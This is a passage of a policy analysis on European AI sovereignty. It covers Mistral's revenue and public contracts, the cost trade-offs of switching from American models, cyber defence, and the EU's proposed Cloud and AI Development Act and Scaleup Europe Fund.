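Suppose a ministry summarises 10 million documents a year, each with 3,000 tokens of text and a 500-token summary (invented numbers). At list prices, this would cost about $31,500 with Large 4 and $440,000 with Claude Fable 5.2. But if correcting a bad summary takes $5 worth of a clerk's time, the saving disappears once Large 4 produces about 0.8 more bad summaries per hundred documents than Fable. The ministry would have to test both models on its own files to find out which was cheaper.

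The ministry's ability to keep working with either matters more for independence. Summarising a letter does not become harder because someone else has a better model, so a substitute that is adequate today should still be adequate in three years. BNP Paribas already does comparable work with Mistral's models on its own premises. The argument from a sufficient substitute therefore holds for this kind of work, provided the machines are available.

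That does not mean customers should switch before anyone cuts them off. Mensch expects European companies to spend about 10% of their payroll on AI, and says customers generally pay no more than half of what a technology is worth to them. A company with an annual payroll of €100 million would then pay €10 million for an American model and get €20 million of value from it, a net gain of €10 million. Suppose a European substitute costs €6 million and provides €15 million of value, a net gain of €9 million. Switching permanently would cost the company €1 million a year, while having no AI for 19 days, the length of the Fable 5 shutdown, would cost about €0.5 million. On these numbers, a permanent switch pays off only if the company expects to lose access for a full year about once a decade. It would do better to use the American model and keep a downloaded substitute in reserve.

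This supports those who, like Paul Röttger, would rather secure access to American models than replace them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, appeals to choice in its paper on the EU's proposed cloud law, *Making the Cloud and AI Development Act work: Expanding capacity, preserving choice* (2026). Its members would lose sales if European buyers had to choose local suppliers, but the appeal is reasonable for a company like the one in the example.

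Mistral earns nothing from customers who use American models and keep a free Mistral model on a disk as a reserve. If most customers do this, none of them pays for the research and machines they would all need in an emergency. Each customer is better off if others pay, so private demand alone may produce too little European capacity. This is the best economic reason for public support.

### Cyber defence

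In security work, how good a defender's model must be depends partly on the attackers. Suppose a hospital's software has 100 flaws. The attackers' model can find 60 of them, but the hospital first finds 40 with its own model and repairs them. If all 40 are among the attackers' 60, 20 flaws remain for the attackers to use. If the two models find flaws independently, about 36 remain, because the hospital has repaired only 40% of the 60. Both numbers rise if the attackers get a better model and the hospital's stays the same. A single remaining flaw may be enough for a break-in.

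Mensch told the National Assembly that people were exaggerating the danger. He said an American competitor was good at "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing), and that Mistral's models could find all the vulnerabilities Anthropic's Mythos was credited with finding. He did not describe a test. Finding a known flaw is usually much easier than discovering it, since the tester knows that it exists and often where to look. His claim is therefore weak evidence that Mistral could have protected anyone from an attacker with Mythos.

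He had a better argument about secrets. He said France could not let Mythos scan the French army's code. If no foreign company may see the code, a weaker model on the army's own machines competes only with human reviewers and other downloadable models, so the quality of Anthropic's best model is irrelevant. Defence supplied 10% to 15% of Mistral's revenue in May, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026).

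Whether European defenders need American models also depends on which models attackers can get. European defenders can download any open-weight model that criminals use. A foreign state with unreleased models would have an advantage over defenders limited to public ones, and so would criminals who got past an American model's safeguards. Against those attackers, a model several months behind may not be good enough, and some European defenders would then depend on American models in the stronger sense.

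### What Mistral promised

A critic in Journal du Net wrote on 17 August that Mistral was leaving its original promise behind. Mensch had described that promise in May, saying that he and his co-founders started the company to oppose an emerging oligopoly and published their models to take power away from established companies. Hosting another developer's open model is consistent with that aim. Leasing data centres to Microsoft is harder to reconcile with it, unless the income lets Mistral build capacity it could not otherwise afford.

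The criticism is stronger if Mistral promised Europe a frontier developer. A blogger, Qiaeru (2026), wrote in September that Mistral would not catch up with the frontier alone and that its own executives said so. Mensch, however, claimed in October that Mistral was only a few months away from the frontier. Qiaeru still welcomed Mistral's hosting of GLM-5.2, because it meant using a good open model from a site near Paris without sending data to China. For that customer, Mistral was useful as a host even without a frontier model of its own.

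Mensch describes sovereignty as a path on which Europe gradually takes over more of the supply chain, starting with AI because its high margins can pay for research. This view allows Mistral to depend on American partners for now, but it makes the company's claims hard to test, since almost any arrangement could count as a step on that path. French officials use a stricter standard. *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue* (Belfiore, 2026) explains that the word has a precise legal definition in France and that the July agreement between Microsoft and Mistral does not meet the criteria of ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency.

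Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has been more optimistic, saying in May that Europe had the "right conditions" to become a global leader in AI. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI*, finds Mensch's account of weak investment and slow administration more credible. The revenue gap supports Szczepanski's view, at least for the next few years.

### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU's main legislative response is the *Cloud and AI Development Act*, which the European Commission proposed on 3 June 2026. It addresses Europe's shortage of data centres and its reliance on foreign cloud companies. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both approve it. It was still going through the legislative process in mid-November, so it cannot have contributed to Mistral's 2026 revenue.

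Under the proposal, governments would assess the risks of foreign control before buying cloud services for critical public work, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. They would then choose among four levels of protection, which Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises. Level 1 requires infrastructure in the EU, and level 2 requires proof of independence from other countries. Level 3 adds European ownership, control and staff. Level 4 requires control of the whole supply chain without foreign interference, which would be very difficult for any provider that uses Nvidia's chips.

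Public buyers would also have to consider how much value a cloud or AI purchase adds in the EU, according to the legislative tracker BILL (2026). Member states would designate zones where companies could build data centres faster. Mensch had asked for quicker permits, so the zones could help Mistral even if it won no additional public contracts.

The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that several European organisations support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Irion and Warso (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, written for the think tank Open Future, that it would more likely preserve the status quo than help a European alternative grow. They are concerned that the proposal treats dependence as a matter of information security and that its legal test, "the preservation of public order", leaves out some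 public-sector work. If they are right, the act would bring Mistral less revenue than the act's supporters hope and foreign suppliers fear.

### Public contracts

Mensch estimated in May that public buyers supplied 20% of Mistral's software revenue, half of it from France. If the same share applied to €1 billion of total sales, public buyers would spend €200 million a year. They would have to spend six times as much to raise Mistral's sales to the €2 billion that would cover its research, if private sales stayed the same. That increase is large but not absurd, since, as Mensch pointed out, public spending makes up nearly half of Europe's economy.

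The French state signed a €6 million agreement with Mistral for 2026 and 2027, according to a Les Échos report relayed by Qiaeru. At €3 million a year, that is 0.3% of Mistral's 2026 revenue forecast. Mensch said that Luxembourg was using Mistral across its central administration and that France was not doing so on a comparable scale. France also buys from Mistral through other contracts, including those with the armed forces and the Caisse des Dépôts, so the €6 million understates the total.

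### The Scaleup Europe Fund and public computing centres

On 4 August 2026, the European Commission completed the legal steps to create the Scaleup Europe Fund, which has a target of €5 billion (European Commission, 2026). The EU's contribution comes from Horizon Europe, its research programme, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Legal steps completed to set up Scaleup Europe Fund* (2026). About a month later, the fund helped lead Mistral's share sale. Lepke, Braun and colleagues, who work for EQT, the private equity firm that manages the fund, write that Mistral was the fund's third investment and that the fund aims to let strategic companies grow with European capital.

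The size of the fund's stake does not appear to be public. An investment of €500 million, for example, would have bought about 2.4% of Mistral. Even the fund's full €5 billion, which it must spread across many companies, would cover only a month of Anthropic's operating costs. EQT also has to invest on market terms, so Mistral still has to earn the fund a return. The fund does give Mistral a European alternative to American venture capital.

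The EU is also building public computing centres, called AI factories, and planning much larger "gigafactories". In April 2025 the Commission set a goal of €20 billion in public and private investment for up to five gigafactories. At Mensch's price of $50 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 465 megawatts over five years, more than twice Mistral's goal for 2027. A notice from Malta's data protection authority, IDPC's *Proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026), described the deployment of both kinds of centre as ongoing in June and said they were meant to serve businesses and researchers broadly.

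These centres could let European developers run more of the experiments that lead to better models. Mensch was lukewarm about the emphasis on size. He said training needs many chips in one place, but a network of 100-megawatt sites can handle customers' requests. Public centres would not raise Mistral's revenue, and if they offered companies cheap capacity, they could take customers from its cloud.

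### Whether protected demand would improve the models

Public contracts can increase a company's sales without improving its products. A supplier has less reason to match a foreign rival if its customers are not allowed to choose that rival. Raconteur warns that the proposed act could push institutions towards certified providers that cannot handle serious AI work. It adds that European cloud companies' combined market share fell from 26% to 10% between 2017 and 2020, while the EU was spending billions on cloud initiatives. Inside Global Tech (2026), citing the Commission, puts the 2017 share at about 29% and also reports a fall. The spending did not reverse the decline, though European companies might have lost even more without it.

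The act's four levels mainly concern where a service runs and who controls it, so a European company might qualify for a contract by hosting a Chinese open-weight model, depending on the final rules. The contract would then pay for European data centres but not for European research into better models.

Mensch told the National Assembly that regulating to keep out American companies does not work, because large companies can bear the costs of new rules more easily and have more lobbyists in Brussels. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, his head of public affairs, called a European preference in public purchasing an imperfect way to create opportunities. Mensch wanted governments to direct their spending towards European research while keeping competition in Europe strong. A government could do this by testing suppliers' models on its own tasks before renewing a contract, so a company that stopped improving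 would lose the business. But Mistral has almost no European rivals in general-purpose models, so the government might have no other European supplier to choose.
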